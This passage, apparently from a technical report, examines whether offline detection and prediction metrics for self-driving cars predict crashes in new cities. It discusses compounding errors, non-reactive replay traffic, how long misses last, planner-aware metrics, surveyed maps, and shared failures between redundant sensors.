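Guo and colleagues suspect that the negative safety correlations arise because the offline traffic does not react to the car. The correlations could also be partly due to chance, because the versions they compared came from late in training, when performance had stabilized, and probably differed little. Wang and colleagues note that the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points from one CARLA run to the next.

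All of these correlations are affected by how much the models differ in quality. Cao and colleagues included planners that only hold a constant speed, and Schreier and colleagues included detectors from halfway through training. Any reasonable score separates a very bad model from a good one, but a company usually has to rank similar versions of one good system, which is much harder.

### How small errors compound

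The most general reason for the mismatch is compounding error, the learner driver's problem from the first section. A path planned 10 cm too far to the right counts offline as one 10 cm error, but on the road it puts the car where human drivers rarely are. The model's training data has few examples of how to return from there, so its next plan is likely to be worse. Unless the model has learned to steer back, the drift grows until the car reaches the kerb.

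A simple calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Model A slips in 1% of moments and never recovers. Model B slips in 2% of moments and corrects itself in the next moment. Offline, A's error rate is half of B's. But over a drive of 100 moments, A has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of leaving its path. On average, A spends 37% of the drive off its path, and B spends 2%.

Several experiments fit this account. When Codevilla and colleagues used side cameras to test models away from the recorded path, the correlation between offline and driving scores nearly doubled. Cao and colleagues found that adding the off-path stage of NAVSIM's two-stage test raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.89. In *NAVSIM*'s experiments, shortening the simulated drives from 15 to 4 seconds brought offline and driving scores closer together, as one would expect if the gap grows with time.

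Wang and colleagues suggest that progress errors compound too. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses very little over a four-second plan. Over a longer route, it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually exceed the time limit. They did not test this explanation.

Guan and colleagues add two causes unrelated to compounding. Offline scores often penalize a path that differs from the recorded one but is just as good, and a car's motion also depends on the controller that turns its plan into steering and braking.

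Errors compound as a model drives, but the drop in offline accuracy between cities reflects only the first error. A model could keep most of its accuracy in a new city but lose its ability to recover from errors there, or the reverse. An offline test would miss the difference because it always restarts from the human driver's position.

### Traffic that cannot react

Recorded road users also cannot respond to the model's car, which can make a plan look either too dangerous or too safe. Suppose the model changes lanes in front of a faster car. The recorded car will run into it and the test will count a collision, although a real driver would probably have slowed down and avoided it. If the model cuts in with half a metre to spare, the recorded car continues as before and the plan passes the collision check. A real driver might brake hard or swerve into someone else.

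Offline scores can also overrate timid plans. A car that waits for a large gap at a junction scores well for safety over four seconds. In real traffic it might wait indefinitely, whereas edging forward would have prompted another driver to let it in.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors in a simulated car, combining each with two planners. The predictors' errors on a fixed dataset did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, larger errors were associated with better driving, but the relationship was too unreliable to support a conclusion.

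The team then measured each predictor's error during its own drives, and this error correlated strongly with how well the car drove. By their estimate, the difference between recorded and actual drives accounts for 77.0% of the original mismatch with one planner and 70.3% with the other. Much of the rest involved computing time. When the simulation ran at full speed, a predictor that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity led to better driving (0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1) than LaneGCN, a neural network that uses a map (0.637). The constant-velocity predictor runs in a thousandth of a second, which leaves more time for planning.

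The difference that Tran and colleagues measured combines two effects, because a car that acts on its own predictions reaches different positions and other drivers respond to it differently. In *NAVSIM*, replacing the simulation's replayed traffic with vehicles that react had little effect on the correlation with offline scores. So the car's own drift may matter more than other drivers' responses, although the reacting vehicles followed only a simple rule for keeping their distance from whatever was ahead.

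The size of these distortions should depend on the place. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that simple displacement errors are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on highways. The same offline score could therefore predict driving fairly well in a spacious suburb but poorly in a crowded city centre.

### Larger and newer versions of one model

The best evidence in favour of offline scores comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained a family of models of one design on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As they increased the computing power used for training, the models' offline errors fell along a smooth curve. They then let the models drive in 30-second simulations with a mixture of replayed and reacting traffic. The number of failures followed a similar curve:

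failures = a × C^b + K

C is the computing power, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that more computing power would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that offline performance can be a good proxy for how well a model drives. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives.

The finding is about imitation as much as safety, because a simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how quickly collisions alone declined. The offline score and the failure rate also share a cause, since both improve when the model is trained with more computing power. Testing the model in a new city doesn't change how much computing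 went into training, so the two measures may not change together there.

Other studies of scale have produced conflicting results. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that offline losses and simulated collisions both decline smoothly as training data grows. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), offline errors also declined steadily with more data, but driving in simulation did not follow the same pattern.

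*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an operator's situation. It treated one version of a planner as the deployed one, retrained it on new recordings, and tested whether the update was better. For a planner called PlanTF, displacement error was lower for the updated version in 6 of 12 runs, but simulated driving was worse in all 12. In the following three updates, two of them to another planner, Diffusion Planner, the measures sometimes agree and sometimes disagree. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

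| Update | Displacement error, before and after | Driving score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights retrained | 3.56 m → 3.37 m | 0.53 → 0.36 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added network, old examples repeated | 2.98 m → 3.84 m | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added network only | 2.98 m → 11.17 m | 0.82 → 0.32 |

In the first row, the offline error improved while the driving became much worse. In the second, the error rose by 29% but the driving did not get worse. The third row is the only one in which both measures clearly showed a collapse. Li and colleagues also found that the two measures ranked the PlanTF updates in a similar order, so an offline score can help in choosing among updates even when it is wrong about whether any of them is an improvement. This suggests taking a nearly fourfold rise in error between cities seriously, but interpreting a rise of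 a quarter much more cautiously.

### Correlation across models and across cities

All the correlations so far come from comparing models on the same roads. They help a company choose a model, but they don't show how one system will perform on different roads.

The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. The table below uses invented numbers for three models in three cities. Each cell gives the offline displacement error, followed by crashes per million miles.

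| | Old Town | Midtown | Broadfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 m, 6 crashes | 0.8 m, 4 crashes | 1.1 m, 2 crashes |
| Model 2 | 0.6 m, 7 crashes | 0.9 m, 5 crashes | 1.2 m, 3 crashes |
| Model 3 | 0.7 m, 8 crashes | 1.0 m, 6 crashes | 1.3 m, 4 crashes |

Within each city, the model with the larger error crashes more, so the correlation across models is 1. A researcher who worked in only one of these cities would conclude that displacement error predicts crashes very well. But along each model's row, error rises from city to city while crashes fall, so the correlation across cities is −1. A company that trained Model 1 in Old Town and judged new cities by the offline drop would avoid Broadfield, the safest of the three.

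If Broadfield instead had 6, 7 and 8 crashes, the correlation within each city would still be perfect, but the correlation across cities would be exactly zero.

Ordinary differences between the cities could produce such numbers. Broadfield could have wide, fast roads with few pedestrians. Many different paths are safe on a wide road, and a small difference in timing becomes a large distance at high speed, so displacement errors grow even though there is less to hit. Old Town could have narrow streets where every car follows nearly the same slow path, which would keep displacement errors small, but crowds of pedestrians would make collisions more likely.

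The table follows two short formulas:

offline error = a + b

crash rate = 10a + d

Here a depends only on the model (0, 0.1 or 0.2), while b and d depend only on the city. Comparing models within a city holds b and d constant, so the result reflects the link through a. If we instead compare cities for one model, a is constant and the result depends on how b and d are related, which the published correlations contain almost no information about.

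In reality, b and d probably share some causes. If unfamiliar lane markings make the system misjudge where its lane is, both its offline error and its crash rate could rise. A perfect reversal like the one in the table is therefore unlikely, but the strength of the true relation across cities is unknown, and a correlation of 0.90 between planners doesn't measure it.

Wang and colleagues' correlation is based on eight planners with PDMS values between 83.4 and 93.5. DiffusionDrive scored 75.0 in Poh and colleagues' Pittsburgh test, well below all of them. Using the correlation to interpret the Pittsburgh result would mean extrapolating beyond its data, as well as applying it to a different kind of change.

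The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Codevilla and colleagues, who tested the same models in two simulated towns. The models were trained only in the first town, and the second also had weather that was not in their training data. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Steering error, Town 1 → Town 2 | Trips completed, Town 1 → Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three cameras, no added steering noise | 0.0004 → 0.0086 | 84% → 8% |
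| One camera, no added steering noise | 0.0007 → 0.0066 | 84% → 4% |
| Balanced mix of turns and straight driving | 0.0011 → 0.0066 | 92% → 56% |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared error | 0.0012 → 0.0061 | 96% → 52% |

The detailed results cover 15 distinct models. All 15 had higher steering error and completed a smaller share of trips in the second town, so a drop in offline accuracy correctly signaled worse driving in every case.

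It was much less informative about how badly things had gone wrong. The models in the second and third rows had the same error in the new town, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. The model with the lowest error at home was among the worst drivers in the new town.

The paper does not report whether the models whose error rose most also lost the most completed trips, but this can be calculated from its printed results. The rank correlation is about 0.5 if the rise in error is measured as a ratio and about 0.1 if it is measured as a difference. Most of that gap comes from two models with an hour or less of training data. They completed fewer than half their trips at home, so their completion rates had little room to fall. Without them, the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.6 by either measure.

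Offline scores are moderately related to how well a model drives, at least for simple models that controlled only the steering. The scores can help identify which models transfer poorly from one town to another. To find out whether drops in offline accuracy also identify which new cities are riskier, researchers would have to score one system offline in many cities and let it drive in all of them.

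## How does a perception or prediction error turn into a crash?

Most perception and prediction errors never affect safety. An error leads to a crash only if it concerns a road user the car has to respond to, lasts until braking or steering can no longer help, and meets nothing else that prevents contact. A crash rate is therefore a sum over all the situations a car gets into:

crash rate = sum over situations of f × m × u

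- f is how often the situation arises, per million miles.
- m is the chance that the system makes a relevant error in that situation and that the error lasts too long.
- u is the chance that nothing else prevents contact, such as a second sensor or a pedestrian who jumps back.

The product E × s × c in the first section treats all errors alike, whereas this sum separates them by situation. A new city can change all three terms, but an offline drop reflects only part of m, because scores such as mAP count errors frame by frame and don't measure how long an error lasts or whether the car needed to react.

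Suppose that pedestrians step into a car's path 100 times per million miles, that the detector misses 1% of them for too long, and that 5% of those misses end in contact. That gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 crashes per million miles. Now suppose the miss rate rises to 3% in two new places, so the offline drop is the same in both. In a quiet suburb where people step out half as often, the crash rate rises by only half, to 0.075. In a crowded centre where people step out twice as often and have less room to escape, so that 10% of misses end in contact, the crash rate rises twelvefold, to 0.6.

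### Braking for a pedestrian

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 11.1 m every second. If it reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 16 m to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 5.6 m + 10.3 m

If a pedestrian standing in the lane becomes visible at 40 m, the car can travel another 24 m before it has to start responding. That takes about 2.2 seconds, so a detector that processes ten frames per second has about 22 chances to find the pedestrian.

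The danger depends on how the detector's misses are spread over those frames. The table compares two hypothetical detectors. One misses pedestrians in random frames, and the other detects each pedestrian in either every frame or none. Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector reports.

| Type of miss | Miss rate, home → new city | Recall, home → new city | Pedestrians missed in all 22 frames |
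|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 5% → 15% of frames | 95% → 85% | almost none → almost none |
| Persistent | 1% → 3% of pedestrians | 99% → 97% | 1% → 3% |

If a detector misses a random 15% of frames, the chance that it misses 22 in a row is 0.15^22, less than one in a billion billion. Its ten-point drop in recall therefore hardly matters here, while the other detector's two-point drop triples the number of pedestrians the car fails to brake for. Average recall cannot distinguish the two patterns, because a detector that misses a random 3% of frames has the same recall as one that misses 3% of pedestrians in every frame.

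Scattered misses are harmless only when there is plenty of time. Suppose the software ignores an object until it is detected in three successive frames, so that the car doesn't brake for every brief false detection. At a miss rate of 15%, the chance of not getting three detections in a row within 22 frames is about 7 in 100,000. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 25 m away, only about eight frames remain. The chance of failure is then 4.7%, compared with 0.4% at a miss rate of 5%. So m can be higher in a city with more parked vans, even if the detector works just as well there.

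Small delays in detection matter when the car has little time left to brake. If the detector finds the pedestrian after 2.5 seconds instead of 2.2, the car is 12 m away and hits them at about 24 km/h.

### How long misses last

Real detectors fall between these extremes, and perception error models are one way to describe where. Such a model is a statistical substitute for a car's sensors and perception software. A simulator already has the true position of every object, so the model only has to add realistic errors before passing the objects to the planner, as Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*:

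car's response = planner(true objects + error)

In some of their tests, each object switches between "detected" and "missed", and the chance of the next state depends on the current one (a Markov chain). This let the team vary the overall miss rate and the average length of a miss separately. If r is the overall miss rate and k is the chance that a miss continues into the next frame, then

average length of a miss = 1 / (1 − k) frames

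chance of missing an object in n successive frames = r × k^(n − 1)

Two detectors can both have 95% recall, and so the same per-frame miss rate (r = 5%), but differ in how long their misses last. If a detector's misses are independent, the chance that a miss continues into the next frame (k) is also 5%, and the typical miss lasts a single frame. If k is 95%, the average miss lasts 20 frames, and the detector misses 1.7% of pedestrians in all 22 frames.

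Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (*PEM*, 2023) fitted models of this kind to real recordings from nuScenes. They ran the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and measured its errors separately by distance, direction and visibility. They did this for camera alone, lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo in a simulator with each set of errors, 500 times per scenario, and treated any approach within 1 m as seriously as a collision.

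When a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, the camera-only version came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the other two versions never did. Detection rates alone would not have revealed this difference, because the camera-only version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. It failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not identify a collision course.

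The team also combined the pedestrian with a slow vehicle ahead. The camera-only car then came within 1 m in fewer runs (59.0%), because that vehicle slowed it down. The same perception errors were less dangerous in this traffic, which is one reason a city's crash rate need not follow its offline scores.

These models leave out phantoms, which are nonexistent objects that the software reports. They are also hard to validate. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, compared error models that seemed to fit their data about equally well and found that a planner performed differently with each. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

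### Which detection errors call for braking?

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For an object moving at constant speed, this is the stopping calculation in reverse:

required braking = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

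In the pedestrian example, the required braking is 1.8 m/s² at 40 m, 4.3 at 20 m and 9.6 at 12 m, which is more than the car's assumed maximum of 6. For a phantom, the average braking multiplied by the duration of the error gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. One phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds and would have slowed it by 26 km/h. Unnecessary braking can also cause a crash if the driver behind is too close.

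The team tested three detectors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. Between 65% and 93% of the detectors' errors fell below the team's thresholds for danger. The remaining 7% to 35% probably overstates the dangerous share, because the team's filter ignores lanes and road boundaries. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with critical scores were outside the self-driving car's path.

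A long miss isn't always dangerous either. For about 16 seconds of one Argoverse 2 recording, the detector BEVFusion produced no matching detection for a vehicle directly ahead. The required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. BEVFusion may also have detected the vehicle but misplaced it, since the test counts a detection more than 2 m off as a miss.

A detector can also make fewer errors of one kind but more of another. On nuScenes, BEVFusion produced 454 critical phantom cars, compared with 4,816 for an older system, AB3DMOT. But it had 919 critical misses of real cars, compared with AB3DMOT's 696. A different confidence setting might change the comparison, since Kaul and colleagues tested only one.

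Better detection may not improve braking decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector on nuScenes images at low and high resolution and passed its detections to a simple braking rule. The rule considers only objects in a corridor 2.4 m wide and chooses whether to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. Switching to high resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames (8%).

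Across several datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the switches that made any difference made the decision worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus in the sharper image that it had previously missed, but the software placed the bus in the car's lane and the rule triggered hard braking. Across 850 scenes, using high resolution throughout did not reliably improve braking.

The experiment changes resolution, not cities, and evaluates each decision separately, so small effects cannot build up as they would on a drive. Still, it is a reason to expect that much of a drop in mAP between cities would not affect braking. The average effect could be close to zero even if the system fails badly in a few frames.

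### Scoring a detector by the resulting plan

Since mAP does not reflect which objects matter for driving, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measure how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural planner on nuScenes to estimate where a car will be at each moment over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and compare the two sets of probabilities:

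PKL = sum over future moments and positions of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability of a position given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose a planner has two possible positions at a single moment, one for driving on and one for stopping. Given the true objects, it assigns driving on a probability of 90%. If a phantom object ahead lowers this to 20%, the PKL is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15. If a phantom object behind the car lowers it only to 88%, the PKL is about 0.002.

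To test PKL, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene. PKL rose more when the deleted vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same regardless. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two metrics ranked in opposite order, and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people's choices matched PKL's ranking.

The survey is weak evidence about crashes. The respondents were online workers watching two-second animations, and some of their comments suggest they had misunderstood the task. In the simulator test by Schreier and colleagues, planner-centric scores predicted collisions less well than mAP did. One possible reason is that PKL penalizes any change of plan, including one that makes the car more cautious. PKL scores also depend on which planner the researchers use.

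PKL can change with driving context when mAP barely does. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that a detector called MEGVII had almost the same mAP when the recording car stood still (0.49) as when it moved very slowly (0.51). Its PKL was ten times higher when the car moved slowly, at 1.35 against 0.13. The two metrics agreed overall but diverged at intersections, in rain and at night. A new city with more intersections and rain could therefore look much worse by one metric than by the other.

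The later *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) looks at both the plan a planner chooses and the costs it assigns to its options. In one example, phantom objects close to the car barely changed the plan but greatly changed those costs, which could have mattered in a slightly different situation. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes into one safety score. This could be useful in a city with unfamiliar road markings, because the danger an object poses depends on where it is relative to the lane the car will take.

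### Prediction errors

Displacement error has the same weakness as mAP. Suppose a model predicts the paths of a car 80 m ahead and a cyclist about to swing out around a parked van. In its home city, its error is 5 m for the car and 0.2 m for the cyclist, an average of 2.6 m. In a new city, the errors are 3 m and 1.2 m, so the average improves to 2.1 m. But if the robotaxi planned to pass the cyclist with one metre to spare, a 1.2 m error could mean that the cyclist is in its path.

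The model updates its forecast many times a second, so it can correct the error once the cyclist starts to turn. As with detection, the error causes a crash only if the correction comes too late for the car to brake or move over.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, give more weight to the road users who affect the car's plan. They first learn a cost function from human driving, which penalizes things like leaving the lane, abrupt control and getting too close to others. They then calculate how strongly the cost responds to a small change in each road user's predicted position. This sensitivity, g, determines the weight of the error:

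planning-informed error = average over road users of weight(g) × ordinary error

In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two predictions with exactly the same displacement error. One veered into the car's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the other veered away and had a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the other vehicle's true path was 0.57. Their weight is 1 plus any excess over the true value, so the dangerous prediction gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one gets 1. (They report a difference of 25%, which is correct if measured from the larger number.)

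On nuScenes, the road users closest to the car usually had little influence on its plan, because many were pedestrians on the pavement. Distance is therefore a poor measure of how much a road user matters to the plan. Trajectron++, the predictor tested, was most accurate for the vehicles that influenced planning most, which suggests that its average error made it look worse for driving than it was. Among pedestrians, its errors were largest for those with moderate influence. Nobody knows whether either pattern would hold in a new city. If predictions became less accurate for influential vehicles and more accurate for others, the average displacement error could stay the same while the danger grew.

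In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea by training the model to avoid the prediction errors that most affect the car's control. They tried it in a driving simulator.

### Estimating the risk of an error

The metrics above judge an error by its immediate effect on braking or planning. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, estimate its effect on everything that follows. Their risk function ρ(s, e) is the future cost to be expected if perception makes error e in situation s. A more cautious version averages only the worst outcomes. They use the function to change how a detector learns:

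training loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, e)

Here λ sets how much risk counts. They also collect more training examples of the situations where errors matter most, using the weight

w(s) = highest ρ(s, e) for any error − ρ(s, 0)

This weight is different from how dangerous the situation is. If a pedestrian is 5 m in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the car will hit them before it even starts to brake, so the detector's error makes no difference and the weight is close to zero. At 17 m, the weight is high because the car can stop only if it detects the pedestrian almost immediately. At 40 m, one missed frame matters little because the detector will have many more frames in which to detect the pedestrian.

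Corso and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. Without evasive action, all 1,000 test encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision. Training on the targeted examples reduced the number of near collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training, and adding the risk term to the loss brought the reduction to 37%. Aircraft flying in straight lines are much simpler than city traffic. The method also assumes that each error depends only on the current situation, so it doesn't suit perception systems that combine information over time, as car software usually does to bridge short gaps in detection.

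A car could also estimate risk while driving. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a warning that part of the perception system has failed, for example because radar reports an obstacle that the camera does not. They construct a plausible alternative to what the system perceived, with the obstacle included, and calculate

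risk = probability that B > θ, given that A ≤ θ

A is the danger of the car's plan in the scene as perceived, B is its danger in the alternative scene, and θ is a limit on acceptable danger. The risk is high when the plan looks safe only because of the suspected error.

They tested the method in simulation with 100 hand-designed failures, including missed vehicles, phantom objects, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. Some failures lasted the whole 20-second scenario and others came and went. Only 24 of the 100 led to a collision. The best version of the method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 cases, on average 4.7 seconds before impact, and gave five false alarms in the 76 harmless cases. A simpler method based on worst-case movements warned of about as many collisions, but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

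The team chose the scenarios by hand, so the 24% figure can't be used to estimate how often real failures cause crashes. It does show that even serious, lasting failures can be harmless. The warning also depends on at least one part of the system perceiving the scene correctly, so the method would not work for a failure shared by all the sensors. In these tests, the team created the alternative view of the scene by adding some noise to the true one.

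### Are any of these methods tested across cities?

Philion, Ivanovic, Piazzoni, Kaul and their colleagues analysed the Boston and Singapore scenes in nuScenes together. Pham Cong and Luong divided their nuScenes data by scene, and Antonante and colleagues reported one result for all 100 scenarios. None of them trained a detector or predictor in one city and measured the danger of its errors in another.

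The closest comparison is between the two datasets that Kaul and colleagues used. On nuScenes, phantom cars from AB3DMOT would have caused more unnecessary braking in total than those from a detector called CenterPoint. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's phantom cars would have caused more than twice as much as AB3DMOT's. The order for missed cars also changed between the datasets. This suggests that a ranking by danger might not hold in new places, but the datasets also differ in how often people labelled them (twice or ten times a second), so location may not be the cause.

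A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a detector trained only in Boston, fit one perception error model to its errors there and another to its errors in Singapore, and compare the lengths of the misses as well as the miss rates. Running both models through the same simulated situations would then separate the change in m from changes in traffic. The main obstacle is getting enough data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a persistent miss rate of 1% from one of 3%, researchers would need nearly 800 pedestrians in each city for whom the car had to brake. The 25 minutes of nuScenes test scenes per city are very unlikely to contain that many.

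## Do maps and duplicate sensors cancel the loss, or fail along with it?

Most of the experiments described so far test a model on its own, but a robotaxi usually also has a map of its streets and several kinds of sensor that cover the same area. A map can prevent many of the road-layout errors behind the offline accuracy drops, as long as the street still matches it. Duplicate sensors can make even a tripled miss rate nearly harmless, but only if they rarely miss the same objects.

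### What a surveyed map supplies

According to the educational website Let's Talk Self-Driving, Waymo's mapping team drives test vehicles through an area before the service launches there and turns their sensor data into a detailed 3D map. The map covers each road's type and dimensions, and the team adds crosswalks, traffic lights and street signs. Waymo (2020) compares its cars to a person who has driven the same road hundreds of times. Because the map already contains the permanent features, the cars' perception systems can focus on whatever moves or changes.

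The planners in NAVSIM receive no such map. They must infer the road's edges and lanes from their sensors, and the benchmark then checks their plans against a surveyed map. They do this badly on unfamiliar streets. When Poh and colleagues separated the training streets from the test streets, the overlap between DiffusionDrive's predicted walkways and the real ones fell from 0.49 to 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. For lane centre lines, it fell from 0.34 to 0.12.

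Road exits made up 41% to 85% of the resulting loss in PDMS, depending on the planner. If a map had prevented all of them and changed nothing else, DrivoR's loss would have shrunk from 3.4 points to 0.5, and DiffusionDrive's from 6.0 to 2.2. Almost all of DiffusionDrive's remaining loss comes from collisions and close approaches, which a map of fixed features does little to prevent.

A planner also has to follow its map. In one left turn, two planners steered off the road, and their plans left the road even on the maps they had generated. A separate check of each plan against the map would have rejected both. The car must also know its position on the map. Many of DrivoR's road exits were by less than half a metre, so a map would prevent those only if the car could locate itself more accurately than that.

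### When the street has changed

A map shows a street as it was when it was surveyed, but roadworks can later move a lane and a burst pipe can close the street. Waymo relies on its perception system to recognize closures and construction that are missing from the map. The car continually compares its sensor data with the map, and if the road has changed, it can choose another route and alert Waymo's staff. Waymo also tells passengers that a car may change course if a situation is difficult to navigate.

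The map and the perception system back each other up in this design, but roadworks can cause both to fail at once. Roadworks make the map wrong and replace the usual lane markings with cones, barriers and temporary signs, which are harder to interpret. Suppose the map is wrong on 1 street in 1,000 and perception misjudges the layout of 1 street in 50. If the errors were unrelated, both would occur on 1 street in 50,000. But if perception misjudges 1 in 5 of the streets where the map is wrong, both occur on 1 street in 5,000.

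This would be a common-cause failure of the map and the perception system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that is supposed to brake if its steering fails. A slippery road can cause the steering to fail and also prevent the car from braking quickly enough.

If a company maps a city just before launch, the map should be most accurate when the perception system has the least experience of the streets. As the system gains local experience, the map becomes outdated unless the company keeps updating it.

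### Crowd-sourced maps and mapless driving

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds its map from data that ordinary cars collect. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), it argues that maps made with lidar are slow to reflect changes in the road because few cars carry lidar. Many cars already have cameras that recognize lane markings, kerbs, poles and traffic lights. These cars can upload short descriptions of those features, so Mobileye can update the map often.

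Mobileye's software also uses the map's three-dimensional lanes to work out where each object is, because a camera image is flat. An error in the map, or in the car's position on it, could therefore misplace pedestrians and vehicles as well as lanes. If a second group of sensors used the same map, the error could affect them too.

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, say their systems can drive without a surveyed map. Tesla relies on cameras, while Wayve designs its software to work with different sets of sensors. An outdated survey can't mislead such a car, and nobody has to map a city before the car can drive there. But the car has to interpret every street from its sensors, so the offline losses on unfamiliar streets apply to it more directly. Poh and colleagues cite tests of two map-drawing models, MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet, which lost 56% and 58%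 of their accuracy on streets not in their training data.

A mapless system may still memorize the streets it was trained on. When Poh and colleagues stopped training DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser to draw maps, the two planners still scored 5.5 and 5.8 points lower if their training had not covered the test streets, apparently because they had memorized locations. In one scene, planners trained on the original split reproduced an error in the benchmark's map and left out a drivable area that the cameras showed. Finding and updating a street that a neural network has memorized is much harder than correcting an entry in a surveyed map.

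### The arithmetic of two sensors

Maps don't contain pedestrians, so for moving objects the backup must be a second sensor. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 relevant object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million. If each miss rate triples in a new city, joint misses rise to only 9 in a million.

In practice, some conditions affect both sensors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximate formula for two systems that each fail with a small probability p:

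chance that both fail = ρ × p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two systems' failures. When p is small, ρ is roughly the fraction of one system's failures that the other shares. The table applies the formula to the same example, in which each sensor's miss rate rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000.

| Share of misses in common | Joint misses per million, home | Joint misses per million, new city | Ratio |
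|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% in both cities | 101 | 309 | 3.1 |
| 10% at home, 30% in the new city | 101 | 909 | 9 |

A benchmark that tests each sensor separately would show a tripled miss rate in all three cases, even though the number of joint misses in the new city varies by a factor of 100. The ratio doesn't distinguish the safest case from the most dangerous one either, because it is 9 in both.

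In the previous section's example, 100 pedestrians stepped into a car's path per million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271 million miles would encounter 27,100 of them. With 9 joint misses per million pedestrians, the fleet would probably detect every one. With 909 per million, both sensors would miss about 25.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that mAP doesn't reveal these shared errors, because it is calculated for either a single detector or the combined output. They propose a measure called coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right. Suppose a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is two-thirds, and no way of combining the two outputs can recover the dog. To learn how much protection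 a second sensor provides in a new city, a company would need to compare coverage there with coverage at home.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

In a car with both cameras and lidar, one sensor may not make up for the other's failure. Many systems merge all their sensor data into one picture of the surroundings, a method called sensor fusion. In one test in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), each object had a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points. The fused detectors' scores fell by about half, much like those of lidar-only detectors, although the objects were still visible in the camera images.

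Newer fused detectors can depend less on any one sensor. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), whose training included examples with missing sensors, keeps 88% of its NDS if all the cameras fail and 80% if the lidar fails. But a dead sensor is easy to notice, and a high average score doesn't show that the cameras will detect the particular objects that a working lidar misses.

Mobileye therefore uses two separate channels, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, as it describes in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). Each channel builds its own picture of the surroundings and can drive a car alone, and Mobileye ran a separate test fleet for each. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

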